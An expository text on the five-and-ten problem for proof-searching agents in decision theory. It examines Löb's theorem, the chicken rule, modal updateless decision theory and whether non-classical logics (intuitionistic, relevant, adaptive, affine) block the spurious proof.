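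Q searches for a proof of the statement X, "if the agent takes $5 it gets 5, and if it does not take $5 it gets at most 5". If X is provable, Q finds the proof and the agent takes $5. X is then true, because its first half describes what happens and its second half is vacuously true. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q therefore finds a valid proof that $5 is best, and the agent takes the $5.

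Vladimir Nesov, who worked on the theory with Slepnev, commented that Q is dangerous because it ignores natural proofs and accepts only a spurious one. Checking that each step is valid doesn't protect the agent from a biased choice of what to prove.

A designer could introduce this bias by accident. Suppose the universe performs a long calculation before paying out $10. The natural proof that $10 is better has to follow this calculation, while the spurious proof can skip it, because it does not depend on what happens if the agent takes $10. A designer might reasonably have the search start with actions likely to have short proofs, and the agent might then find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation ended in a payment of 0, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right action.

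Limiting the length of proofs doesn't reliably protect against this, because Löb's theorem has a version for proofs of limited length. It is also hard to calculate how much a particular limit would allow. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how much longer the shortest proof of P can be than a given proof of □P → P.

An agent that is unsure what it will do, for example because its hardware might fail, can still reach a bad decision. *Embedded Agency* observes that an agent that is 95% certain it is in a five-and-ten problem can go wrong within that 95% in the same way as an agent that is fully certain.

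### Playing chicken with the universe

Slepnev's 2011 agent already contains a repair. Before it looks for any conditionals, it follows an additional rule:

- If PA proves A ≠ a for some action a, take a immediately.

This is the chicken rule, which Nesov had stated earlier that year as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Researchers describe the agent as "playing chicken with the universe" because it threatens to falsify any proof that it won't take a given action.

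The rule works because PA is sound. Suppose PA proved the spurious conditional A = 10 → U = 0. It also proves A = 10 → U = 10, so it would prove A ≠ 10. The agent would then take $10, making A ≠ 10 false. Since PA proves nothing false, it doesn't prove the spurious conditional, and the agent finds only the correct values. The same argument shows that the agent takes only the second box in Newcomb's problem.

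In the numbered derivation, the rule blocks line 8. Lines 4 to 6 still hold, so if PA proved A = 5, it would also prove A ≠ 10. But the agent would now respond to that proof by taking $10, so PA can no longer derive □(A = 5) → A = 5, and Löb's theorem no longer applies.

The rule leaves the vacuous conditional and Löb's theorem in place, but PA can no longer prove what the agent will do. The agent takes $10, which we can prove if we assume that PA is sound. If PA proved this, it would also prove A ≠ 5, and the agent would take $5.

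The wiki article *5-and-10* gives an informal version of the problem that shows why such a threat never has to be carried out. An agent reasons that it will never choose $5, that choosing $5 therefore implies any utility, however high, and that it should choose $5. This cannot happen if the agent's formal system is sound, because the agent would be doing what it had proved it would not do. A sound agent can therefore go wrong by undervaluing an action it rejects, but not by overvaluing the action it takes. The chicken rule uses this difference by treating a proof that the agent won't take an action as the best possible reason to take it.

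### Benson-Tilsen's theorem

Benson-Tilsen asked whether an agent could avoid the problem in some other way, by choosing a better search order. His result covers agents without a separate chicken rule and makes the following assumptions:

- The agent has finitely many actions and a halting oracle for PA.
- For each action, it tries possible utilities in a fixed order that it knows, and keeps the first one for which PA proves the conditional. It then takes the action with the highest value.
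- The utility depends only on which action the agent takes, not on how it decides.
- The universe is transparent, meaning that PA proves the correct conditional for each action.

For each action, the agent ends up with either the true value or the first value it tried. If PA proves a conditional with a wrong value, then this conditional and the correct one together imply that the agent doesn't take the action. PA therefore proves every conditional about that action, including the one the agent tried first. So the agent's choice depends only on the true values and the first values it tried, and the theorem gives the rule for computing it.

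For two actions, leaving ties aside, the agent takes the worse one exactly when the starting value for the better action is lower than both the starting value and the true value of the worse one. In the five-and-ten problem, this gives:

| First value tried for $5 | First value tried for $10 | Action taken |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 1,000 | 4 | $5 |
| 3 | 4 | $10 |
| 5 | 10 | $10 |

In the third row, the agent makes the right choice for a bad reason. PA proves that the agent won't take $5, and the agent values $5 at 3.

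Benson-Tilsen concludes that, to be safe whatever the true values are, the agent must start every search at the highest possible utility or, if there is none, at a formal symbol ∞ that ranks above every number. Suppose instead that action A has the lowest starting value, and that some possible utility is higher. If another action really yields that utility, the agent will never take A, however good A is.

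The agent first checks whether PA proves "A = a → U = ∞", which is the chicken rule in another form. No action yields ∞, so PA could prove this only by refuting A = a, and the agent would then rank a above every action with an ordinary value. Benson-Tilsen therefore calls playing chicken "the only way to win".

The argument is convincing if utilities have no upper limit, but it has small exceptions if there is one. Suppose the only possible utilities are 0, 5 and 10, and there are two actions. An agent that starts at 10 for the first action and 5 for the second always gets the best available result if it breaks ties in favour of the second. This agent still starts close to the maximum, so the exception doesn't offer a real alternative.

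The assumptions exclude more important cases, since a universe containing other proof-searching agents may not be transparent and no actual agent has a halting oracle. Still, the theorem shows that a sensible-looking search order, such as trying small utilities first, isn't enough for the agents it covers.

Benson-Tilsen calls the chicken rule "unappealing", because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. He also questions whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent evaluates an action by conditioning on the statement that it takes that action, which is impossible if the statement has probability 0. The obvious counterpart of the rule is to take any action that has probability 0, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this may only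 raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal. He took his result as "small evidence" that agents who know all the consequences of their beliefs cannot avoid limiting their self-knowledge, and as a reason to study agents who don't know all of them.

### A version without an explicit rule

In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Benja Fallenstein traces the problem to the comparison between actions. An agent that only wants a utility of at least 7 can act as soon as it proves "if I take this action, I get at least 7". It then takes the action, which makes the "if" true, so it gets at least 7. It never relies on a conditional about an action it rejects. By contrast, an agent that takes $10 by default and switches to $5 if it can prove that $5 is better has to evaluate both actions, and the five-and-ten argument can mislead it.

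Modal updateless decision theory gets the best outcome by applying such a test to one outcome after another. Soares and Fallenstein describe the procedure:

1. Go through the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome, go through the actions in a fixed order.
3. If PA proves that the action leads to that outcome, take the action and stop.
4. If no proof exists for any pair, take a default action.

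In the five-and-ten problem, this agent first looks for an action that yields 10. PA proves A = 10 → U = 10, so the agent finds one and never checks whether some action yields 0. If PA refuted A = 5, it would also prove A = 5 → U = 10. An agent that checked $5 before $10 would then take $5, contradicting what PA had proved. The search order thus has the effect of the chicken rule without a separate instruction. An agent that checks $10 first takes it, and PA can harmlessly prove that it does.

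The name comes from provability logic, a modal logic for statements about what PA proves, in which we can write the agent as a formula. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains the translation. Let p be "the agent takes $10" and q "the utility is 10". If the agent checks $10 first, then p ↔ □(p → q). The universe pays 10 exactly if the agent takes $10, so q ↔ p. Substituting p for q gives p ↔ □(p → p). PA proves the tautology p → p, so the agent takes $10. According to *A primer on provability logic*, if every p on the right is inside a box, the formula has a solution, and all its solutions are equivalent. A computer can find it, although the calculation may be slow for long formulas. So we can work out what these agents would do, even though nobody could build the oracle they use.

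The procedure still works only if PA can prove something useful. Soares and Fallenstein warn that PA may be too weak if other agents in the environment are searching for proofs about what this agent will do. If PA proves no conditional, the agent takes its default action, even if that action is bad.

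## Does giving up excluded middle or explosion prevent the bad decision?

The chicken rule and modal updateless decision theory change how the agent searches for proofs. We could instead keep the search and change the logic. To test a logic, we replace PA throughout the five-and-ten derivation with a version of arithmetic that uses that logic, so □P now means "the new system proves P". Then we check whether lines 1 to 9 are still theorems. The obvious candidate to fail is line 6, where the supposition □(A = 5) leads to a proof of the worthless conditional A = 10 → U = 0.

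### Intuitionistic logic

Heyting arithmetic (HA) has the axioms of PA but uses intuitionistic logic. It proves line 6 as PA does, because intuitionistic logic keeps ¬P → (P → Q). HA also satisfies the three derivability conditions, and the usual proof of Löb's theorem only chains conditionals, so it doesn't need excluded middle. HA therefore proves A = 5. Since everything HA proves is also a theorem of PA, the agent takes $5.

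The derivation could still use excluded middle when it reasons about the agent's program, which has instructions of the form "if the oracle answers yes, stop; otherwise try the next value". To reason about both branches, HA would need the statement "either HA proves this conditional or it does not", which it cannot prove in general. The five-and-ten derivation doesn't need this statement because the agent never reaches an "otherwise". Line 3 shows that the oracle answers yes to the first question about $5, and line 7 derives the same for $10 from the supposition □(A = 5).

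Benson-Tilsen's general theorem does divide into such cases, because the formal system itself has to prove that the agent ends up with either the true value of an action or the first value it tried. For example, suppose an agent tries the values 1,000 and then 5 for taking $5, and tries 4 first for taking $10. If HA proves A ≠ 10, the agent values $10 at 4. It values $5 at 1,000 if HA proves A = 5 → U = 1,000, and at 5 if HA does not, so it rejects $10 either way.

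HA cannot derive that one of these two cases holds, but it can still derive A ≠ 10. If the agent took $10, the conditional about 1,000 could be neither provable nor unprovable, which is a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that intuitionists accept such a reductio ad absurdum when the conclusion is negative. HA therefore proves □(A ≠ 10) → A ≠ 10. By Löb's theorem it proves A ≠ 10, so the agent again takes the $5.

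The issue doesn't arise for an agent that has no oracle and only checks proofs up to a certain length. There are only finitely many possible proofs of at most a million symbols, so HA can prove whether or not a statement has one by going through them all. The argument then needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) introduced such a version for systems with limited memory and processing speed.

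The chicken rule repairs the intuitionistic agent as it does the classical one, because HA is sound too. Oddly, though, it also prevents HA from proving that the agent will take either $5 or $10, which PA proves easily. Heerkens notes that in HA, as in pure intuitionistic logic, "P or Q" is a theorem only if P is a theorem or Q is. So if HA proved that the agent takes $5 or $10, it would also prove which, and the agent would respond by taking the other. The agent can manage without this theorem, since it only needs a conditional about each action.

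### Minimal logic and "5 equals 10"

Minimal logic has no rule for inferring P → Q from ¬P, so the usual proof of line 6 doesn't work in it. A post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, proposed using minimal logic for logical counterfactuals, which are suppositions that a mathematical fact, such as the output of a known program, is different from what it is.

Part of the motivation was that explosion looks out of place among the rules of logic. If we read proofs as programs, falsity is a type with no values, and explosion is a function that takes a value of that type and returns a value of any type. The function can be written as a list of instructions, one for each possible input, and the list is empty because there are no inputs. Proof assistants such as Coq accept such functions, but general-purpose programming languages can leave them out with few practical problems.

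When a commenter asked for a specific model of the five-and-ten failure in minimal logic, the proposer adapted Benson-Tilsen's argument to the proposal's "5-equals-10 problem". In arithmetic, the failure returns through the equation 5 = 10, to an extent that depends on how we define falsity.

Minimal logic treats ¬P as P → f, and in arithmetic the obvious candidate for f is 0 = 1. Heerkens shows that 0 = 1 implies every arithmetical formula φ, without using explosion. The proof is by induction on how φ is built up:

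1. If 0 = 1, then every number equals 0. This holds for 0 itself. If it holds for x, then x + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1 = 0, so it holds for x + 1.
2. All numbers are therefore equal, so every equation is true.
3. If φ and ψ both follow from 0 = 1, then so do φ ∧ ψ and φ ∨ ψ. So does φ → ψ, because we can prove ψ and ignore φ.
4. If φ(x) follows for every x, then so do "φ(x) for all x" and "φ(x) for some x".

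Defining ¬φ as φ → 0 = 1 makes explosion a theorem of minimal arithmetic, because 0 = 1 then implies every formula, including negations. A ≠ 10 now means A = 10 → 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 implies U = 0, we get A = 10 → U = 0, which restores line 6. The rest of the derivation also holds, because we can rewrite each negation in it as "implies 0 = 1", and Heerkens proves that this version of minimal arithmetic has the same negation-free theorems as HA.

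We could try to avoid this by leaving f undefined. Some false equations then imply f, but f doesn't imply 0 = 1. However, line 6 has another proof that doesn't mention f. Suppose A = 5 is a theorem. If A = 10, then 5 = 10, and subtracting 5 from both sides gives 0 = 5. The payoff for taking $10 is then 10 = 5 + 5 = 0 + 0 = 0. So if A = 10, then U = 0.

In some of Heerkens's models of this system, the numbers form a circle, like the hours on a clock. On a circle of five numbers, 0, 5 and 10 are the same number, but 0 and 1 are different. The supposition A = 10 therefore yields U = 0, U = 5 and U = 15, but not U = 1. This failure is milder than classical explosion, but it includes the conditional that misleads the agent.

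The system with an undefined f has a more serious weakness. Heerkens proves that it cannot represent some simple functions, such as the one that sends 0 to 0 and every other number to 1. The usual encoding of proofs as numbers relies on such functions, so it isn't clear that the agent could use this system to reason about its own proofs. If it couldn't, we would have no proof of Löb's theorem for the agent, but the weak arithmetic would be protecting it.

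### Armstrong's proposal to use relevant logic

Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *Paraconsistency and relevance*, suggested relevant logic for the same purpose. In his example, the agent gets 5 if it outputs 1 and 10 otherwise. Let L be the sentence: "If the agent outputs 1, it gets 5, and if it does not output 1, it gets −200." An agent that accepts L will output 1. The first half of L is then true by calculation, and the second half is true because its antecedent is false, so accepting L makes L true. Armstrong hoped that this would no longer happen if "if … then" required a real connection, even if the agent still used Löb's theorem.

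To choose a logic, he looked at William of Soissons's argument for explosion, which goes from A to "A or B" and then uses ¬A to reach B. Armstrong started from the single premise "A and not A" and saw four ways to stop the argument:

- Deny that "A and B" entails A. He thought this too basic to the meaning of "and".
- Deny that A entails "A or B". Some logics do this, but the book he was reading didn't cover them.
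- Deny that we can chain valid steps into a longer proof. He asked what use a proof system would be if one couldn't build on earlier results.
- Deny that ¬A and "A or B" entail B. This rule is called disjunctive syllogism, and it is the one he gave up.

Giving up disjunctive syllogism is not enough to deal with L. Classical logic treats P → Q as equivalent to "¬P or Q", which follows from ¬P by the second rule on the list. Armstrong keeps that rule, so an agent that reads its conditionals this way would still prove L's second half vacuously, and it needs a conditional that means more than "¬P or Q".

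JonathanLivengood made a closely related point in a comment on the original version of the post, which confused explosion with vacuous conditionals. Armstrong accepted the criticism and corrected the text.

Armstrong's follow-up, *If you can't be right at least be relevant*, describes a logic with a suitable conditional. It has thirteen axiom schemes and two rules of inference, including modus ponens, which derives Q from P and P → Q. In this logic, we cannot establish P → Q just by adding P to the axioms and proving Q, because the proof might not use P. An agent working out the consequences of an action must therefore keep track of whether its proof used the action.

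The logic R also blocks line 6 of the five-and-ten derivation. That line relies on A ≠ 10 → (A = 10 → U = 0). The classical proof of this formula uses the supposition A = 10 only to contradict A ≠ 10, and the supposition has no connection with the payoff. Without line 6, the agent has no reason to value $10 at 0, so line 8 fails and Löb's theorem cannot be applied.

Another commenter, endoself, had two objections to the whole approach. One was that a system that believes both A and ¬A has already made a mistake, so it is too late for a logic to limit what follows from the contradiction. This objection doesn't apply to the five-and-ten agent, because its theorems are consistent. The agent only supposes something that contradicts them, which it has to do to evaluate an action it won't take.

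His other objection is that nobody had explained why any particular paraconsistent logic (one without explosion) is right for this problem, and this is harder to answer. Armstrong himself called the semantics of relevant logics "bizarre". Whether A → B is true at one "world" depends on pairs of other worlds, some of them impossible, that are linked to it by a three-way relation. He mentions a more intuitive reading, in which the first world is a channel between two sites and A → B means that if information A is available at one end, B is available at the other. But this reading gives no reason for an agent to use such conditionals to compare its options.

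### A relevant proof of the worthless conditional

R on its own blocks line 6, but the agent also reasons about numbers. Slaney's *A Fresh Look at Relevant Number Theory* (2024) describes R♯ ("R sharp"), which combines the axioms of PA with the logic R. Neither Armstrong nor Slaney considers the following derivation, but we can check each step against Slaney's axioms. As in line 6, we suppose that A = 5 is a theorem, and we treat A and U as names of numbers.

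| Step | Conditional | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 10 → 5 = 10 | the theorem A = 5 and the axiom x = y → (x = z → y = z) |
| 2 | 5 = 10 → 0 = 5 | the axiom x + 1 = y + 1 → x = y, five times |
| 3 | 5 = 10 → 0 = 10 | 0 = 5 from step 2, together with 5 = 10 |
| 4 | A = 10 → U = 10 | the source code of U |
| 5 | A = 10 → U = 0 | U = 10 from step 4, together with 0 = 10 from steps 1 and 3 |

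Step 5 is the worthless conditional, which we derived without a vacuous step. The proof uses the supposition A = 10 to get both U = 10 and the false equation 5 = 10, so it satisfies R's requirement that the antecedent be used in deriving the consequent. Steps 3 and 5 each use an assumption twice, which R allows because it keeps contraction.

Slaney reports a theorem that determines which other payoffs we could derive. In R♯, a = b implies c = d exactly when the difference between a and b divides the difference between c and d. So 5 = 10 implies 0 = 10, because 5 divides 10, but not 0 = 1. Supposing A = 10 therefore lets us derive U = 0, U = 5 and U = 15, the same pattern as on Heerkens's circle of five numbers.

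In R♯, 0 = 1 implies every other equation, since 1 divides everything, but it doesn't imply every formula. Slaney describes a model with only one number, where 0 = 1 is true but the conditional 0 ≠ 0 → 2 + 2 = 4 is not. Heerkens's induction fails at conditionals, because in R we can't prove φ → ψ just by proving ψ. This doesn't help the agent, since a false claim about its payoff is an equation, so 0 = 1 still implies it.

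One might blame the derivation on the labels of the actions. Suppose we replace the actions 5 and 10 with two unrelated symbols, "left" and "right". Step 1 then gives only left = right, which has no arithmetical consequences. But the payoffs are still numbers, and they lead to the same false equation:

1. If A = left is a theorem, then so is U = 5, by the source code of U.
2. The source code also gives A = right → U = 10.
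3. Since U = 5 is a theorem, U = 10 → 5 = 10.
4. So A = right → 5 = 10.
5. 5 = 10 gives 0 = 5, and since U = 5 is a theorem, U = 0.

The same steps apply to Armstrong's example, where the second option is not to output 1. If the agent provably outputs 1, then U = 5 is a theorem, and "the agent does not output 1" implies U = 10 and therefore 5 = 10. We can again derive U = 0 from this. If we extend the arithmetic to negative numbers, we should also be able to derive the −200 in L, because 5 and −200 differ by a multiple of 5.

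Replacing the payoffs with symbols too would prevent the agent from deriving a payoff of zero. It could still derive five = ten, and so conclude that going right yields "five". The two actions would then look equally good, and the agent would take the worse one if it broke ties in that action's favor. It also could not do arithmetic with its payoffs, such as adding up the results of several choices.

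With numerical payoffs, whether this derivation harms the agent depends on divisibility. If the payoffs were 5 and 12, and the actions were represented by symbols, supposing that the agent takes 12 would imply 5 = 12. The derivable payoffs would then be 5, 12, 19 and so on. Since none is below 5, the agent might see a tie but would not value the better action below the worse one. The agent would be safer with 12 than with 10, although nothing about the decision explains why it should be.

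This partial protection disappears if the agent also needs fractions. Slaney uses a simple example to show why R♯ has trouble with them. If 4 = 6, then 4/6 = 1, and since 4/6 = 2/3, it follows that 2/3 = 1 and so 2 = 3. But 4 = 6 doesn't imply 2 = 3 in R♯, because 2 doesn't divide 1. One solution is to add an axiom that makes every false equation imply 0 = 1. Every false equation then implies every other, so the agent could derive any payoff for the action it rejects.

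*Sketch validity criterion for logical counterfactuals* proposes that supposing a false mathematical statement should change only the statements that directly depend on it. R♯ partly meets this criterion, since supposing 5 = 10 leaves 0 = 1 false. But the supposition still changes the payoff, which is what the agent wanted to know.

It is less certain whether the complete five-and-ten argument works in R♯. Slaney notes that an embedding of classical arithmetic in R♯ is enough to establish Gödel's theorems there. However, the five-and-ten argument needs the derivability conditions as relevant conditionals, and the embedding doesn't provide them in that form. Without them, we can show that a proof of A = 5 would lead to a proof of the worthless conditional, but not that R♯ proves A = 5.

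Some failures don't depend on Löb's theorem. One example is the earlier program that always outputs Low, where High, Medium and Low would earn 3, 2 and 1. R♯ proves that the program earns 1, and the payoff rule implies that it would earn 2 if it output Medium. So "it outputs Medium" implies 1 = 2, which implies 0 = 1 and therefore every equation, including U = 3. A separate program that used R♯ to evaluate the outputs could still recommend Medium.

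### Adaptive logics

Relevant logic rejects disjunctive syllogism even where it would do no harm. Suppose a database states that Anna is in Rome and that she is not. It also states that Bert is in Paris or Oslo, and that he is not in Oslo. We want to conclude that Bert is in Paris. Classical logic allows this, but it also allows the conclusion that he is on the moon, because the entries about Anna contradict each other. Relevant logic allows neither conclusion.

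Adaptive logics, which Armstrong describes in *Adaptive logics the best of both worlds*, are an attempt to get only the conclusion we want. Such a logic combines a strong system, usually classical logic, with a weaker one, such as a relevant logic. A proof may use the classical rules as long as it doesn't rely on a contradiction, and each line records which premises it assumes to be consistent. If a contradiction turns up, the reasoner marks the premises responsible and erases everything it derived from them by classical rules. From then on, it may apply only the weaker logic to those premises, unless it later finds that other premises were responsible.

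This procedure doesn't protect the five-and-ten agent. Its theorems are consistent, so the classical rules stay in force and line 6 goes through.

Armstrong suggested a version that avoids this problem. The agent would label each statement of the form "I take action a" as potentially contradictory from the start, and could use it as a premise only in relevant logic. This blocks the classical proof of line 6, but not the proof through 5 = 10, which uses only relevant steps.

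Adaptive logics also make it hard to know when a conclusion is safe. Armstrong distinguishes conclusions the agent can derive at the moment from safe ones, which it will never have to withdraw. Anything the weaker logic proves is safe, but in general no algorithm can determine which other conclusions are safe, or even list all the safe ones. The agent would have to act on results that it might later retract. Armstrong remarks that an ideal agent of this kind would be even more impossible to build than the theoretical agent AIXI, which is already uncomputable.

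He didn't expect any of these logics to solve the problem and thought "some sort of proper probabilistic approach to logical truths" was more promising. In the comments on his first post, DanielLC had suggested reading A → B as "B is very probable given A". On this reading, a false A doesn't automatically make A → B true. The commenter twanvl replied that the probability of B given A is undefined if A has probability 0. Benson-Tilsen later described the same difficulty for agents that are certain they won't take an action.

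*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) develops an approach of the kind Armstrong had in mind. Its algorithm assigns probabilities to all arithmetical statements, including claims about the outputs of long computations and about its own probabilities, and refines them over time. But probabilities don't settle how to evaluate an action the agent won't take. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes the Troll Bridge problem, in which agents that rely on conditional probabilities still do "silly things". The post suggests that agents should not compute counterfactuals from conditionals, but its author had not yet built such an agent.

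## Does limiting the reuse of assumptions prevent it?

Intuitionistic, minimal and relevant logic keep contraction, which the usual proof of Löb's theorem needs. Affine and linear logic drop it, so the proof fails at one step. Affine logic is the cleaner test of whether dropping contraction helps the agent, because it keeps vacuous conditionals, so only Löb's theorem is in doubt.

### The line of Löb's proof that uses contraction

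Suppose PA proves □P → P. We want to show that it also proves P. Gödel's method of constructing self-referential sentences gives us a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then P", or L ↔ (□L → P). The philosopher Graham Priest sets out the rest of the proof in Inference (2021), and in a slightly shortened form it runs as follows:

| Line | Statement | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
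| 1 | L → (□L → P) | the construction of L |
| 2 | □L → □(□L → P) | line 1, D1 and D2 |
| 3 | □L → (□□L → □P) | line 2 and D2 |
| 4 | □L → (□L → □P) | line 3 and D3 |
| 5 | □L → □P | line 4 and **contraction** |
| 6 | □L → P | line 5 and the supposition □P → P |
| 7 | L | line 6 and the construction of L |
| 8 | □L | line 7 and D1 |
| 9 | P | lines 6 and 8 |

In line 4, □L occurs twice because the proof uses it once for the fact that L is provable and once, through D3, for the fact that PA can prove that L is provable. Line 5 merges the two occurrences into one. Line 4 holds in affine logic, but affine logic has no rule that leads from it to line 5.

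Lines 7 and 9 can both use line 6 without contraction because line 6 is a theorem, not an assumption, and we can prove a theorem again whenever we need it. Even linear logic allows this, just as it allowed any number of purchases when we wrote the price list as axioms. No line uses weakening, so the proof is also valid in relevant logic as long as the derivability conditions hold as relevant conditionals.

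This argument also works inside PA, so PA proves the formalised version of Löb's theorem, □(□P → P) → □P. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou, 2026) verifies both versions by computer for theories that contain IΣ₁, a fragment of PA with restricted induction.

In the five-and-ten derivation, every line up to □(A = 5) → A = 5 uses its supposition only once, so dropping contraction doesn't affect those lines. Only the final step, which applies Löb's theorem, might fail without it. If A = 5 is unprovable, the oracle can answer "no" when the agent asks about A = 10 → U = 0. The agent then finds A = 10 → U = 10 and takes the $10.

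### Curry's paradox

A very similar argument proves things that are false. Let C be the sentence "if this sentence is true, then 2 + 2 = 5", and let T stand for "C is true". If we assume that a sentence and the claim that it is true are always equivalent, then T is equivalent to T → 2 + 2 = 5, and we can argue:

1. T → (T → 2 + 2 = 5), by the equivalence
2. T → 2 + 2 = 5, by contraction
3. T, because line 2 is C itself
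4. 2 + 2 = 5, from lines 2 and 3

This is Curry's paradox, named after Haskell Curry, who published a version about properties in 1942. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017), the version about truth appeared in 1955 in the same paper as Löb's theorem. Löb credited it to a referee, now known to have been the logician Leon Henkin, who noticed that the proof method also produced a paradox in ordinary language.

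Priest points out that the two arguments have the same structure. In each, we take a property, truth or provability, and construct a sentence equivalent to "if this sentence has the property, then P". We then show that if the sentence has the property, then if it has the property, P follows. Contraction removes the repeated condition, and two uses of modus ponens give P. The nested conditional is immediate for truth, but deriving it for provability requires the derivability conditions and the supposition □P → P.

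Most logicians accept Löb's proof and blame the paradox on the assumption about truth, holding that some instances of "C is true if and only if C" are false. Priest finds this unsatisfactory. Every instance of □P → P, by contrast, is true if the axioms of arithmetic are, and "prove" seems to mean something like "establish", so he thinks we should expect an axiom system for arithmetic to prove all these instances. Such a system must reject some step of Löb's proof, and he sees only two candidates, contraction and modus ponens.

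Priest suspects that arithmetic without contraction would lose many standard results, and he prefers to give up modus ponens. He describes inconsistent arithmetics that prove every arithmetical truth and every instance of □P → P, without proving every sentence. In these arithmetics, P → Q means "¬P or Q", so our agent would still have its vacuous conditionals.

Neither argument uses negation, which explains why weakening the rules for "not" did so little to block Löb's theorem. The philosopher Peter Geach made this point about Curry's paradox in 1955. He thought one could not resolve it "merely by adopting a system that contains a queer sort of negation".

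In *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument*, Roberts (2021) finds the same dependence on reuse in a more general setting. Georg Cantor's proof that some infinite sets are larger than others uses a "diagonal" argument, and William Lawvere later found an abstract theorem that covers this argument and many like it, including the constructions behind Gödel's results. Roberts shows that the theorem's proof needs a way to duplicate an object, turning a into the pair (a, a), but not a way to discard half of a pair or swap its halves. Duplicating corresponds to contraction, and discarding to weakening.

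### A system in which Löb's theorem fails

The usual proof uses contraction, but the theorem might have another proof that doesn't. In *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics*, Beklemishev and Shamkanov (2016) investigate whether Gödel's second theorem holds without contraction. Their results are also relevant to Löb's theorem, since Gödel's is a special case of it.

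They work with a sentence p that is equivalent to its own refutability, p ↔ □¬p. Write ⊥ for a contradiction. The main step in their proof is that p yields □⊥:

1. p yields □¬p, since the two are equivalent.
2. p also yields □p. By D3, □¬p yields □□¬p, and we can replace the inner □¬p with p.
3. □p and □¬p together yield □⊥.

Gödel's theorem follows, because if the system proved its own consistency, ¬□⊥, it would also prove ¬p. By D1 it would then prove □¬p, which is equivalent to p, so the system would be inconsistent.

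The argument uses p twice, in steps 1 and 2. But p is equivalent to a formula that begins with □, so the argument needs only what Beklemishev and Shamkanov call □-contraction, which lets us use an assumption of the form □A more than once, rather than contraction for all formulas. The same is true of Löb's proof, where the only formula we contracted was □L.

To get from □⊥ back to p, we have to show that if a contradiction is provable, so is ¬p, which means "if p, then a contradiction". The proof of the contradiction doesn't use p, so we need weakening to add p as an unused assumption. With both rules, every sentence that is equivalent to its own refutability is also equivalent to □⊥, so up to equivalence there is only one such sentence. Weakening restricted to formulas that begin with □ is enough here too.

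To find out whether □-contraction is necessary, Beklemishev and Shamkanov constructed a system, S, that lacks it. S has self-referential sentences and a box that obeys D1 to D3, and its propositional logic is classical logic without contraction. It has weakening, so it is a kind of affine logic. S does not prove □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥, the formalised version of Gödel's second theorem. Formalised Löb's theorem therefore fails in S, because this formula is the
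special case where P is ⊥.

Löb's theorem itself also fails in S. The counterexample is a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, H ↔ □H. Henkin asked whether such a sentence is provable in arithmetic, and Löb proved his theorem to show that it is. S proves □H → H, which is half of the equivalence, but it doesn't prove H. Under the rules of S, a proof of H must end by deriving H from □H, and the proof of □H must end by deriving □H from H. Any proof of H would therefore contain a shorter proof of H, and so on without end, which is impossible because proofs in S are finite.

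This argument assumes that no proof can take a detour through an unrelated formula. Beklemishev and Shamkanov show this with a cut-elimination theorem, which states that the cut rule, used to chain proofs together, adds no new theorems to S.

They also describe a variant called S\*, which allows some infinite proofs. In S\*, whenever □P → P is provable, P is too, so H becomes provable. But the formalised version of Gödel's second theorem still fails. Löb's theorem can therefore hold in a logic without contraction while its formalised version fails.

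S thus shows that D1 to D3, self-reference and weakening do not together imply Löb's theorem. This matters for the agent because A = 5, like H, is equivalent to its own provability. In PA, the five-and-ten derivation gives □(A = 5) → A = 5. For the converse, suppose the agent takes $5. Then the oracle must have found a proof of A = 10 → U = 0. PA also proves A = 10 → U = 10, so it proves A ≠ 10 and hence A = 5. If the box in the agent's arithmetic behaved like the box in S, A = 5 would be unprovable and the agent would take the $10.

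However, S contains no arithmetic. Its box is an operator that obeys certain rules. The box in PA abbreviates a statement about numbers that encode proofs, and arithmetic might prove more about those numbers than the rules of S provide. Beklemishev and Shamkanov report that this happens in a version of PA based on affine logic, citing Shamkanov's then-unpublished work. That system has no general contraction rule, but □-contraction and Gödel's second theorem still hold in it. They conclude that nobody has yet found a convincing mathematical theory based on a weak logic in which the theorem fails.

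Dropping the rule would not help an agent that used such an arithmetic. If the arithmetic could describe the agent's program, line 5 of Löb's proof would still be valid, the agent could still prove the vacuous conditional, and it would again take the $5.

### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

Losing Löb's theorem would also have a drawback, because programs such as DupocBot rely on a version of it to cooperate with their copies. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the theorem in the same way for FairBot, a similar program with no limit on proof length.

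James Payor found a result that can replace Löb's theorem for this purpose. Payor's lemma states that if a system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, gives this proof:

1. x → (□x → x), a tautology
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2
3. □(□x → x) → x, the premise
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by D1
6. x, from lines 3 and 5

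The tautology in line 1 uses weakening to add the unused assumption □x. No line uses contraction. Line 3 is used twice, but it is a theorem, like line 6 of Löb's proof. The proof also doesn't use D3 or a specially constructed sentence like L.

The two proofs therefore rely on opposite structural rules, and each needs its rule only for formulas that begin with □. Where the derivability conditions hold, this gives:

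| Logic | Usual proof of Löb's theorem | Proof of Payor's lemma |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, intuitionistic, minimal | works | works |
| Relevant (R) | works | blocked in line 1 |
| Affine | blocked in line 5 | works |
| Linear, without ! | blocked in line 5 | blocked in line 1 |

S has weakening and satisfies D1 and D2, so Payor's lemma holds there even though Löb's theorem fails. The lemma is therefore not just Löb's theorem in another form.

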